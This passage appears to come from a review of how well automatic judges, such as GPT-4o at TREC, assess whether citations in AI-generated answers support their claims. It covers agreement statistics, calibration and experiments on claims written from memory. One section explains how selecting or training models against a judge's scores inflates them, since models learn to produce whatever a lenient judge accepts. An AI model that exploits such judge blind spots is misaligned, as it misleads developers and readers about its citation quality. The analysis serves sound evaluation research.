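The largest comparison of labels comes from TREC's 2024 competition. Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o and assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judge 45 submissions on 36 topics drawn from recent Bing searches. For each sentence of an answer, the judge read the first cited passage, usually 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose full support, partial support or no support. They instructed GPT-4o to apply the "according to" test and give a label without an explanation.

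On 22 of the topics, the assessors labelled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without seeing GPT-4o's label, and they chose the same label 56% of the time. On the other 14 topics, with 4,165 pairs, they could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and they agreed with it 72% of the time. The label counts imply kappas of about 0.33 and 0.57, respectively.

The higher figure is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because a person who sees a plausible label may accept it with less scrutiny, especially in a borderline case. The two conditions also covered different topics, and the second set may have been easier. The 56% figure is the better estimate of how often a person working independently would choose GPT-4o's label.

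Much of the disagreement ran in one direction. Working from scratch, assessors chose "no support" 2,338 times and GPT-4o chose it 1,211 times. GPT-4o chose partial support 2,421 times, compared with 1,652 for the assessors, and full support 3,110 times, compared with 2,752. The published figures are enough to work out how the labels combined, as rounded percentages of all pairs:

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
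|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| Partial | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| None | 6 | 15 | 14 |

GPT-4o gave the more generous label for about 31% of the pairs and the stricter one for about 13%. The most common disagreement was over passages that the assessor judged irrelevant and GPT-4o labeled partly supportive. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes labeled a passage partly supportive when it shared the sentence's theme but supported none of it. GPT-4o also missed information at the end of long sentences, and in one case treated police and security specialists as the same.

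The assessors made mistakes too. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gives both ages, but the assessor chose "no support". Another sentence was about Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup. The assessor chose "full support", although the printed part of the passage never mentions Styles. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew about the topic or didn't read to the end of the passage.

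Despite this, the rankings were similar. Kendall's tau between the human and automatic scores for whole submissions was above 0.79, which means that both kinds of judge put roughly nine in ten pairs of submissions in the same order. GPT-4o gave most submissions higher scores than the assessors did, but this did not change the order much. The same submission came first for precision on the 22 topics with both, scoring 0.793 from the assessors and 0.868 from GPT-4o.

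The remaining tenth of the pairs includes many of the close comparisons that a developer would care about. For example, the team TREMA-UNH entered two versions of its system. The assessors gave the first a fairly clear lead in precision (0.777 to 0.709), but GPT-4o scored the second higher (0.861 to 0.846).

### What the re-judged disagreements can show

When an assessor and GPT-4o disagree, either could be wrong, so Thakur and colleagues randomly sampled 537 disagreements, about 15 per topic, and had another person label them from scratch. They also gave the sample to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta.

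| Kappa with | GPT-4o | NIST assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Third person, pairs first labelled from scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Third person, pairs where assessors saw GPT-4o's label | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1, pairs first labelled from scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Llama 3.1, pairs where assessors saw GPT-4o's label | 0.46 | −0.06 |

In the from-scratch condition, the third person chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time, the assessor's 31%, and neither the rest of the time. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can be "a reliable alternative" for judging support.

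The result does show that the assessors' labels can't be assumed correct, so GPT-4o's 56% match with them is not its accuracy, which could well be higher. The kappas support little beyond this. The sample contains only pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had already disagreed, so whenever the third person matched one of them, they failed to match the other. Values near zero on this sample therefore don't mean that people agree about support no better than chance. On a random sample of citations, two people would presumably agree far more often.

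Over all the pairs, GPT-4o would match a third person about nine percentage points more often than the assessors would, which is a smaller difference than 0.29 against −0.03 suggests. Where the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, the third person must match both or neither, so those pairs can't favour either of them. The whole advantage comes from the other 44% of pairs, where the third person matched GPT-4o 20 points more often than the assessor.

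This result also depends on one person, the third judge, who seems to have been lenient. That judge rated 50% of the sampled pairs as fully supported, whereas the assessors had rated 47% of them as unsupported and GPT-4o had rated about half as partially supported. A judge as strict as the NIST assessors might have agreed with them instead. Llama's agreement with GPT-4o is also weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because language models trained on similar text may share habits, such as choosing "partial support" when unsure.

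A more informative design would have two trained people label a random sample independently. Researchers could then check whether GPT-4o matches each person as often as the two people match each other. A few projects have done this on a small scale, including *FACTUM* (2026), which describes a method for detecting false citations from a model's internal activity. *FACTUM* used Llama 3.1 70B to label its data, and two people checked 100 of the labels. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71 and with the model at an average kappa of 0.68. On that evidence, the model was nearly as good as another person, at least for the narrow questions it had to answer. But 100 items are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the two kappas.

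### TREC 2025 and the effect of similar systems

For the 2025 competition, Upadhyay and colleagues compared NIST's assessors with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 17 topics. They again found high rank correlations for whole submissions and more scatter on individual topics. The assessors and the model ranked the same five submissions highest on weighted recall, in a slightly different order.

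GPT-OSS scored nearly every submission higher than the assessors did, but by varying amounts. The top submission scored 0.84 from the assessors and 0.95 from GPT-OSS, while one in the middle of the table, which used GPT-5, scored 0.41 and 0.68. A reader would conclude that either well under half or about two-thirds of the GPT-5 system's content had support, depending on which score they saw. Readers therefore need to know who or what did the judging to interpret either score.

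Rank correlations at TREC are also high partly because the participating systems varied widely in quality. In 2025 the assessors' scores for weighted recall ran from close to zero up to 0.84, and any reasonable judge can distinguish systems that differ so much. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, measured this effect for systems that write long research reports. They had experts rank three reports at a time by overall quality, split each ranking into pairs, and checked whether an automatic score based on content, relevance and citations ranked each pair in the same order. The score matched the experts 71.4% of the time for three systems of clearly different quality, but only 44.6% of the time for the three best systems. The experts also agreed less with one another about the best systems, though the drop was smaller, from 64.1% to 57.0%.

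These percentages count ties as a separate outcome and cover overall quality, so they aren't directly comparable with TREC's. They still suggest that a tau of 0.8 across systems of mixed quality is weak evidence that a judge can tell two strong systems apart. As systems improve and their scores get closer, the same judge may become less useful for ranking them.

### Experts and automatic judges on technical sources

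In a separate study of citations, Hwang and colleagues had 15 researchers in artificial intelligence and language processing assess 80 claims from computer-science reports against the excerpts the reports cited. A claim counted as fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it. The automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached the same verdict as the researchers on full support in 69% of cases. On individual citations, which it judged one at a time, the figure was 75%.

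When the automatic judge disagreed with human judgment about full support, it was more lenient in 85% of cases (roughly 21 of 25 claims). The exact percentage is uncertain with so few claims, but automatic judging was also more lenient at TREC. Leniency is more dangerous for a reader than strictness, because a claim that passes wrongly is unlikely to be checked again.

Part of the disagreement came from Elicit, a commercial research assistant whose claims often confused the researchers. Without its reports, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations. Rashkin and colleagues had raters reject unclear sentences before looking at the source. An automatic judge without such a step may choose a plausible reading of an unclear sentence and look for support for that reading.

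Agreement also seems to depend on the human judge's expertise. In a separate exercise, four experts compared reports on questions near their own field, and five experts compared reports on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. The automatic citation recall scores matched the experts' preferences in 63.3% of the first group's 60 comparisons and 53.3% of the second group's 75. Hwang and colleagues think people with deeper knowledge have more specific expectations of how thoroughly a source should back a claim. The samples were small, and the experts chose which claims to check, which were not always the ones the automatic judge examined. If the difference is real, agreement with ordinary annotators will overstate how well an automatic judge would satisfy a specialist.

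Agreement can be high even on specialised material. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, an expert audited a sample of the automatic judgements, and the average kappa was 0.82. However, that average covers whether the cited law or case exists, whether it applies, and whether the report describes it faithfully. It is presumably easier to agree on whether a source exists than on whether it supports a claim.

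### Comparing eight judges

Current models are better judges than GPT-3.5 was, but paying for the most expensive one may not help much. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They tested the models on 624 pairs of claim and citation from one long report on 25 subjects, from sourdough baking to black holes. They had deliberately introduced errors into many of the claims. One such claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source is relevant but contradicts the claim.

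Each of the eight judges decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. On support, kappas with the correct labels ranged from 0.580 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.701 for Claude Opus 4.6. F1 scores for supported claims ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and all the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges are statistically indistinguishable on support. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini, which had an F1 of 0.710 on support and the best score on relevance.

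The conclusion about cost is plausible, but overlapping intervals don't establish that the judges are equally good. All eight judges labelled the same 624 pairs, so a test comparing their labels on each pair could detect differences that the separate intervals don't show.

The labels treated as correct also call for some caution. Six language models labelled everything first, and a human reviewer then checked their decisions and settled the cases where they disagreed. Experience at TREC suggests that people agree more with a label they have already seen, and a reviewer would find it hard to overturn a unanimous verdict from six models. Two of the eight judges were also among those six models. GPT-5-mini ranked first on relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on support.

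Leung and colleagues don't think this overlap explains their results, and the difficult cases give their view some support. On the 115 support decisions that had divided the six original models, GPT-5.4-mini had the best F1 of the eight models, although it had not helped produce the labels and had the lowest kappa overall. The six original models agreed with the reviewer on only 43% to 67% of these cases. So a judge can do well on average but poorly on the citations that most need checking.

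An F1 score also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Leung and colleagues found that judges with similar F1 scores differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones. They recommend also measuring "pass-rate drift", the share of citations that a judge accepts minus the share it should accept. A positive drift means the judge is too lenient.

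### Calibrating a judge against known answers

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected cited answers from systems that search and summarise scientific papers, and had five automatic judges check the same answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the judge. Someone who compared two systems using figures from two papers could easily mistake a difference between judges for a difference between systems.

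They also tested the judges on 208 pairs of claim and passage from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people had labelled.

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, 3 billion parameters | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

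GPT-4o rejects more than half of the supported claims here, whereas at TREC it was more lenient than people. A model's leniency evidently depends on the instructions, the material and the people it is compared with.

Most of the difference between these judges comes from how strict they are about calling a claim supported. Three of them give a score from 0 to 1 as well as a verdict, and Goo and colleagues checked how often each scored a supported claim higher than an unsupported one. AttrScore did so 88% of the time, DeBERTa 90% and GPT-4o 87%, with wide, overlapping margins of error. Once the researchers allowed for its more lenient threshold, the small AttrScore model was therefore about as good as GPT-4o at telling the two kinds of claim apart.

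On the systems' own answers, these three judges mostly agreed about which citations were supported but rarely flagged the same citations as unsupported. Their agreement on what to flag was between 0.27 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 means that two judges flag exactly the same citations. If two judges each flagged 100 citations, fewer than a third would be the same. Kappa would also be low here, but it wouldn't show that the disagreement was confined to the rejections.

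The proposed remedy is to set the threshold using citations whose correct labels people have already established. A developer first decides what share of unsupported citations the judge may miss, called α. They then take n citations known to be unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position k as the threshold:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 unsupported citations and an α of 0.1, k is 90, so the judge flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest score among the known ones. If a new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, the judge has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if the judge is mediocre.

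The guarantee covers only the share of bad citations that the judge catches. To catch 90% of them, a mediocre judge may also flag many good citations, which someone then has to check. The guarantee also requires the new citations to resemble the labelled ones. If a system makes subtler mistakes than those in the labelled set, its unsupported citations will tend to score higher, and the judge will miss more of them. Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating with unsupported examples from the field where the judge will be used.

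Their own figures show why this is necessary. On SciFact, the judges rejected between 10% and 75% of the supported claims. If they had rejected supported claims at the same rates in the systems' answers, each judge would have flagged at least 10% of the citations, even if all the citations were good. Yet the share flagged ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The systems' claims must have been much easier to match to their sources than SciFact's, perhaps because the systems had stayed close to the wording of the passages. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's error rates on one collection and use them to correct its scores on another.

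### Selecting answers by the judge's own score

All of these comparisons assume that the systems wrote their answers without regard to the judge. When a developer uses the judge to choose answers or train the system, the judge's scores become less trustworthy. Gao and colleagues tested a simple case, in which ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. The workers from Surge AI then rated both the chosen answers and answers ChatGPT had written in the ordinary way.

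| Citation recall | Workers | ALCE |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA, ordinary | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| ASQA, best of four | 79.3 | 83.9 |
| ELI5, ordinary | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| ELI5, best of four | 59.7 | 63.0 |

The selection improved the citations, but on ASQA the workers' score rose by 4.6 points and the automatic score by 8.6, so almost half of the apparent gain was absent from the human ratings. On ELI5 the gap was much smaller, with rises of 8.9 and 10.2 points. These gaps are imprecise because they come from answers to only 100 questions, but an inflated automatic score is to be expected. Choosing the highest-scoring of four answers favours answers with good citations, but also answers with bad citations that the judge mistakenly accepted.

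The automatic score was within a point of the workers' score on ordinary ASQA answers, but 4.6 points too high after selection. A validation study done before anyone optimises against a judge may therefore not hold afterwards. More selection should make this worse, because a set of 100 answers is likely to contain more that the judge overrates than a set of four.

In TREC's 2025 results, one submission ranked 17th for weighted recall when people assessed it and sixth when GPT-OSS 120B did. This suggests how much a team could gain from suiting a particular judge, but Upadhyay and colleagues do not explain the difference, and it may have nothing to do with selection to suit the judge.

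The same problem is worse in training. Leung and colleagues point out that when a judge's verdict serves as the reward, a model learns to produce whatever the judge tends to accept. A lenient judge would reward loosely related sources, and a judge that overlooks the ends of sentences would not penalize errors there. In both cases, the model's automatic score would still go up.

Developers can reduce the problem by using one judge for selection or training and a different one for the final score. This works only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. In the disagreements from TREC 2024, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the human assessors, so an answer wrongly accepted by one model would have had a good chance of being accepted by the other. Human ratings of the selected answers, like those Gao and colleagues collected, are a safer check, and even a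 modest sample can reveal a large gap between automatic scores and human ratings.

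## Experiments that change the claim, the citation or the source

Agreement rates show how often automatic judges and people differ, but not why a judge errs, because ordinary answers vary in wording, subject and sources at once. Some researchers therefore change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They have strengthened a claim while keeping its citation, spread the evidence over more documents, and split sources into larger or smaller pieces. Others have altered or removed the sources to test whether a system used the passages it cites.

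### Strengthening the claim

Sodium valproate is a drug for epilepsy. One published passage describes its use in pregnancy as "associated with up to a 40 per cent risk" of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child. Suppose an answer cites this passage for the claim that using valproate in pregnancy *results in* a risk of up to 40%. The citation is real and on the right topic, but it doesn't support the claim. An association means only that the disorders are more common among children whose mothers took the drug. The cause could be the drug or something else about the mothers, such as their epilepsy, whereas "results in" means that it is the drug.

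This pair of claims comes from ForceBench, a test for citation judges that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, built from existing collections of cited answers. Each item has one passage, a claim that the passage supports, and a slightly stronger claim that it doesn't. The stronger claims go too far in one of five ways:

- **Relation:** an association becomes a cause, as with valproate.
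- **Certainty:** evidence that men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–62 becomes a statement that they were.
- **Scope:** a trial in children with a type of prolonged seizure becomes a trial in patients generally.
- **Time:** the number of casinos in New Jersey as of 2019 becomes the current number.
- **Numbers:** a typical range of 1.5 to 2.0 for Ebola's reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, becomes exactly 2.0.

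Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs, with instructions to ignore whether a claim was true. Their agreement on which pairs to accept had a kappa of 0.78. After settling the disagreements and filtering the pairs further, Wang and colleagues used 198 of them to test Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. Each model scored the two claims in a pair separately, and passed if it scored the supported claim strictly higher.

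The judges failed on 47.2% of the pairs when the prompt asked whether the passage supported the claim fully, partially or not at all, and on 24.5% when it asked whether the passage justified the claim at its full strength. The second prompt worked equally well whether or not it named the five kinds of exaggeration. With a control prompt that directed them to irrelevant qualities, such as fluency, the judges failed on 50.9%, so the prompt's length or detail doesn't explain the improvement. The judges most often noticed changes such as turning an association into a cause, probably because the wording makes them obvious. They more often missed changes to numbers, dates and expressions of doubt.

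These rates count a tie as a failure. Under the stricter prompt, a judge either accepts or rejects each claim, and the published averages imply that nearly all the failures were ties or unusable responses. In a tie, the judge may have accepted both claims, which would mislead a reader, or rejected both, which is merely too strict. Wang and colleagues recognise that rejecting both may be safer, but their failure rate doesn't separate the two.

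Ties also help explain why a simple count of shared words failed on only 32.8% of the pairs, a lower rate than the language models had with the ordinary prompt. The count rarely gives two claims exactly the same score, and wording that moves away from the passage usually lowers the score a little. But the average difference between the two claims was only 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.333 for the models. A difference that small would make it hard to decide which claims to reject.

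ForceBench shows that the usual question about support is too vague to catch many exaggerations, and that developers can make their judges noticeably better by rewording it. It doesn't show how many exaggerated claims judges miss in ordinary answers, because Wang and colleagues selected passages with a clear limit that a claim could overstep.

### Spreading the evidence over several documents

Suppose someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A system that answers "1960" is wrong, whatever it cites. Another system might give the right date but cite only the second document, leaving out the evidence that Kinshasa is the capital. Most benchmarks score both simply as poor citation.

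*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) separates the two with a benchmark called CiteControl. Its questions have known answers and known evidence, and each comes with about 20 documents, most of them irrelevant. The main score covers only the questions a model answers correctly. It is the share of the necessary documents that appear among the model's first *k* citations. The limit prevents a model from raising its score by citing everything.

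They tested 18 models. The table gives this score as a percentage for five of them on three of the four datasets. RepliQA questions need one document, MuSiQue questions need a chain of two to four, and NeoQA questions mostly need two invented news articles.

| Model | RepliQA | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.6 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.8 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
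| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

Every model above three billion parameters scored over 95 when there was one document to find. All of them, including GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, did worse when there were several. They usually cited too few documents, and tended to leave out those that led to the final answer, such as the document that identifies Kinshasa as the capital, and cite only the one that contained it.

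A lack of matching words doesn't seem to cause the difficulty. Answers in the fourth dataset are only "yes" or "no", so they can't match the wording of the evidence, yet most models cited the right document almost every time. Some NeoQA questions ask for the time between two events, which neither article states. Most models cited the evidence for these questions more completely than for questions where one article contained the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that an obvious match in one document leads a model to neglect the other.

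Filtering out wrong answers makes the score easier to interpret, but each model is then scored on a different set of questions. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, scored 50.0 on MuSiQue, slightly above Llama 3.3 70B. It had answered only 1.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 29.6% for Llama, and those few were probably among the easiest. Scores are therefore comparable only between models with similar accuracy.

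How much an omitted document matters depends on the reader. Someone who knows that Kinshasa is the capital can verify the date from one document, but someone who doesn't will also need the other to tell whether the coup happened in the right city. CiteControl requires both documents. This is probably the better standard for systems that answer complicated questions, since people are more likely to ask about matters they don't know well.

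Buchmann and Gurevych also found a partial remedy. They combined a model's own citations with scores from a search program and with attention values, internal weights indicating how strongly the model connects its output to each part of its input. The combination improved the average score of all six models they tried. The search program was especially useful for documents early in a chain because, unlike the other methods, it matched documents against the question as well as the answer.

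### Changing the size of the citation

A citation to one sentence is quick to read, but the sentence may depend on those around it. If it begins with "he", the reader needs an earlier sentence to know who that is. The sentences that identify Mayer and Adams only by surname, on which raters and experts disagreed in the study by Rashkin and colleagues, raise a similar problem.

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the size of the cited unit affects citation quality. They gave 585 questions about long documents to four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Each model always received the entire document, divided into numbered chunks, and cited the chunks by number. The only change to the document was the chunk size, which was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences.

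Larger chunks naturally contain more evidence. To control for this, Wang and colleagues compared statements only if they cited similar amounts of text in total, which they calculated as

V = number of cited chunks × sentences per chunk

Eight single sentences and one chunk of eight sentences both give a V of 8. Within each range of V, a language-model judge calculated citation F1 from the share of cited chunks that were relevant and how well the cited text as a whole supported the statement.

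The smallest available chunks never had the best score. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and range, the best size was four or eight sentences, and in the other four it was 16 or 32. When Llama 3.3 70B cited between 8 and 15 sentences, its F1 was 0.372 with single sentences and 0.667 with chunks of eight. Moving from single sentences to the best overall chunk size changed answer correctness only slightly, by between −2.3% and +4.4% across the four models.

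Chunk size can also reverse the ranking of models. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, GPT-OSS 120B came last of the four models with two-sentence chunks and first with 16-sentence chunks. The best size also varied with the task. For statements in the same citation range, Llama 3.3 70B did best with four-sentence chunks on questions that combine separate facts, and with 16-sentence chunks on summaries of government reports, where the evidence tends to form long continuous stretches.

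The method probably exaggerates the advantage of larger chunks, for two reasons. One is the way it measures precision. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, three of them relevant. Precision is 3/8 if they count as eight citations but 1 if they count as one chunk, although the reader gets the same text. Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which they judge on all the cited text together, can't be inflated this way, and that it fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 combinations. That is good evidence that very large chunks cause problems, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement from one sentence to four or eight is real. Some of it probably is, since recall peaked at eight sentences for the two largest models in one range.

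The other reason is that the comparison may mix easy and difficult claims. In the range from 8 to 15 cited sentences, a statement with eight-sentence chunks can cite only one chunk, since two would make 16. A statement that cites single sentences falls in this range only if the model listed at least eight of them. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 1,077 statements of the first kind and 339 of the second, and a claim that seems to need eight separate citations is likely to be harder to support. The main analysis also leaves out statements that cite just one sentence, which is what people who favour short citations have in mind.

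Even so, a short passage seems a sensible default when a system has to choose the evidence. This fits Zhang and colleagues' clinical-guideline results, in which Claude Opus 5 often quoted too little. ALCE's 100-word passages, perhaps four or five sentences each, are already about the right size. ASQA let annotators paste one or more supporting sentences, which is better still if they choose well, because the length can vary with the claim. The evidence against citing a whole page is less direct, because the largest chunk in the experiment was 32 sentences. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure how quickly or accurately people could check citations of different sizes.

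### Claims written from memory

Language models learn many facts in training, so a model may write a claim from memory and then attach a passage that happens to agree. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers Berlin and cites a document that states this. The answer and citation would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already knew it and looked for a match.

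Some researchers call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on what the model wrote. A citation that a model adds to fit an answer it already had is "post-rationalized". Nobody can tell a faithful citation from a post-rationalized one by reading it, so researchers have to change the model's input to distinguish them.

In an early experiment of this kind, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) replaced all of a system's sources at once. Their system, described in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, led the public KILT leaderboard for ELI5, a set of Reddit questions. When they replaced the Wikipedia paragraphs it had retrieved with random ones, the average word-overlap score of its answers barely changed, from 24.42 to 24.20. Volunteers who compared the answers had no consistent preference. With one setting of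 the system, they preferred the answers based on relevant paragraphs by 40% to 33%, and with another, they preferred those based on random paragraphs by 37% to 31%. The other comparisons were ties.

Krishna and colleagues found a likely reason in the dataset. At least 81% of the validation questions also appeared in the training set in different words, so the system could draw on answers it had already seen. The answers were also fairly poor with either set of paragraphs, and volunteers strongly preferred answers written by people. The system was small by current standards and didn't attach citations to its sentences, so its results are weak evidence about current products. But they exposed a weakness in KILT's combined score, which gave credit when a system retrieved the right page and wrote an answer similar to the reference, without checking whether the page had contributed to the answer.

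Wallat and colleagues tested citations directly, using Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answered questions from Natural Questions using five Wikipedia passages, and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources, and the researchers checked whether it now cited that document.

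The added phrases were usually two to four tokens long, too short to support a claim. Among new answers that repeated the added phrase, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was a random one, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their test can't show this. It measures how often the model cites a document that the researchers have baited, not how often its original citations were post-rationalized. The model might have taken the fact from the right passage and then matched the phrase carelessly when adding citations. The results are good evidence that Command R+ chooses citations partly by matching words, especially among documents on the right topic. They don't show whether its answers came from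 memory, and they cover only one model.

Removing documents tests their influence on the answer itself. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that removes one document at a time, generates the answer again and calculates

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of citations

where both changes run from 0 to 1. With ten documents, this takes eleven runs per question, so they switched it off for their main evaluation of 7,405 questions. Their results on influence come from one worked example.

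The question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The system correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents. According to the removal test, one of the cited documents had little influence, while seven of the eight uncited documents had substantial influence. Faizan and Alharthi call this a "citation-influence gap" and label the less influential citation "hallucinated".

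That label seems unjustified. The average influence was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so if this is the average over the ten documents, even the lowest must have scored at least about 0.65. Removing almost any document, even one unrelated to either director's nationality, evidently made this small model reword most of its answer. Removal can also mislead by understating a document's influence. If two documents contain the same fact, a model that used one of them can still get the fact from the other.

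### Replacing a fact with a false one

Researchers can learn more by leaving the documents in place and changing a fact in them. Suppose the retrieved passages date the first *Ice Age* film to 2002, and a researcher changes this to 1975 throughout. A model that now answers 1975 has followed the passages. One that still answers 2002 must have got the date elsewhere, presumably from its memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with 800 ASQA questions for each of six open models. They excluded cases where the original value appeared in the question. An early version of the experiment left the value in some passage titles, where a model could still read it, which roughly doubled the apparent share of answers from memory.

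After this correction, between 1.2% and 15.7% of each model's claims came from memory, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model had the lowest share and the largest had the highest, at 13.3%. The models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages. Among the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory had a citation.

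The result depends on how far the false date is from the true one:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may therefore follow a plausible passage and reject an absurd one, which is often what a reader would want. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model did better than simply following or rejecting the passage. It gave both the date in the passage and the date it had learned in training, with a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as following the passage.

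They also found that entailment models could not tell claims based on the passages from claims made from memory. They attribute this to the answering systems choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. That can't explain this result, though it does hold for ordinary answers, where a claim that matches its passage has support wherever it came from. Here the researchers had removed the true value from every passage, so each claim from memory conflicted with its citation, and a good entailment model should have rejected it. The main entailment model probably failed to detect the changed numbers. It gave one system's passage-based claims an average score of only 0.214 out of 1, although nearly all of them cited a passage containing the claimed value.

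The experiment has other limits. It covers only claims that contain a number, and models of up to 14 billion parameters. Three graduate students checked 120 of the labels, and their majority verdict matched 82.8% of the labels that could be compared.

More fundamentally, the experiment shows whether a model follows its memory or the passage when they conflict, but in ordinary use they usually agree. Qwen2.5 7B could give the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the false passages for 191 of those. This doesn't show whether it would have relied on its memory, the passage or both if the passage had been accurate. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their best detection method measures what a model knew rather than what it used. The method was also too inaccurate to be useful for flagging citations.

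### Whether source use matters to someone checking a claim

Researchers disagree about whether a citation needs to show where a claim came from. Buchmann and Gurevych want models to cite relevant documents even for facts the models could produce from memory, so that people can verify the answer. This is called corroborative attribution, and the "according to" test is a version of it. Contributive attribution identifies what influenced the output. Wallat and colleagues think citations should also do this, and that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave the citation out.

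For a reader who opens the source and can understand it, the corroborative view seems right. Someone who wants to check that Berlin is the capital of Germany needs a document that states it, and would be worse off if the model left out the citation because it could answer from memory. A historian who remembers a date and then finds it in a reliable book has confirmed it, so it is hard to accept Abbas and colleagues' argument that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce, even if the two agree. If anything, agreement between two separate sources is stronger evidence than a copy of one, although a model's memory of a fact may come from the same Wikipedia article as the cited passage.

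A better objection is that a system that produces an answer before searching may look only for passages that agree with it. If it produces 1492 from its training as the date of the duchy of Châtellerault, it can cite the mistaken Wikipedia table and leave out a passage that gives 1515. The reader would find real support for the claim and no sign of the conflict. But the reader would be misled in the same way if the system had taken the date from the table. In both cases, the remedy is to search for passages that contradict the claim, which doesn't require knowing how the system arrived at it.

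Whether a system used the document it cites matters more when readers can't or don't check. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, where the documents are complex and a reader may struggle to judge whether they support the answer. Such a reader is likely to take a citation as a sign that the system consulted the document, and will be misled if it didn't. Answering from memory might also produce more of the exaggerations in ForceBench, though none of these experiments tested this. For example, a model could write from memory that a drug causes a disorder, then cite a passage that reports only an association.

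An organisation also needs a system to follow its documents when they change. If a company moves a deadline by three years and updates its policy, an employee needs the new date, even if the old one appears throughout the model's training data. The experiment with false dates tests this almost directly. When Abbas and colleagues changed dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5 14B kept the old one in 8.5% of the cases they could classify. An employee who trusted the citation without opening the document would not notice the discrepancy and would miss the deadline.

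## Cited answers in public products and what readers do with them

Most of the benchmarks and experiments described so far give a system a fixed set of documents. A search product has to find its sources on the open web, where some pages are wrong and others change or disappear. Its users, unlike annotators, can also ignore the citations.

### Four search products in 2023

Liu and colleagues audited answers they collected from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat between late February and late March 2023. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not yet attach citations to their sentences. The 1,450 queries included old Google searches, essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford, and new questions from Reddit. The team submitted the Reddit questions as soon as they appeared, before search engines could index the original discussions.

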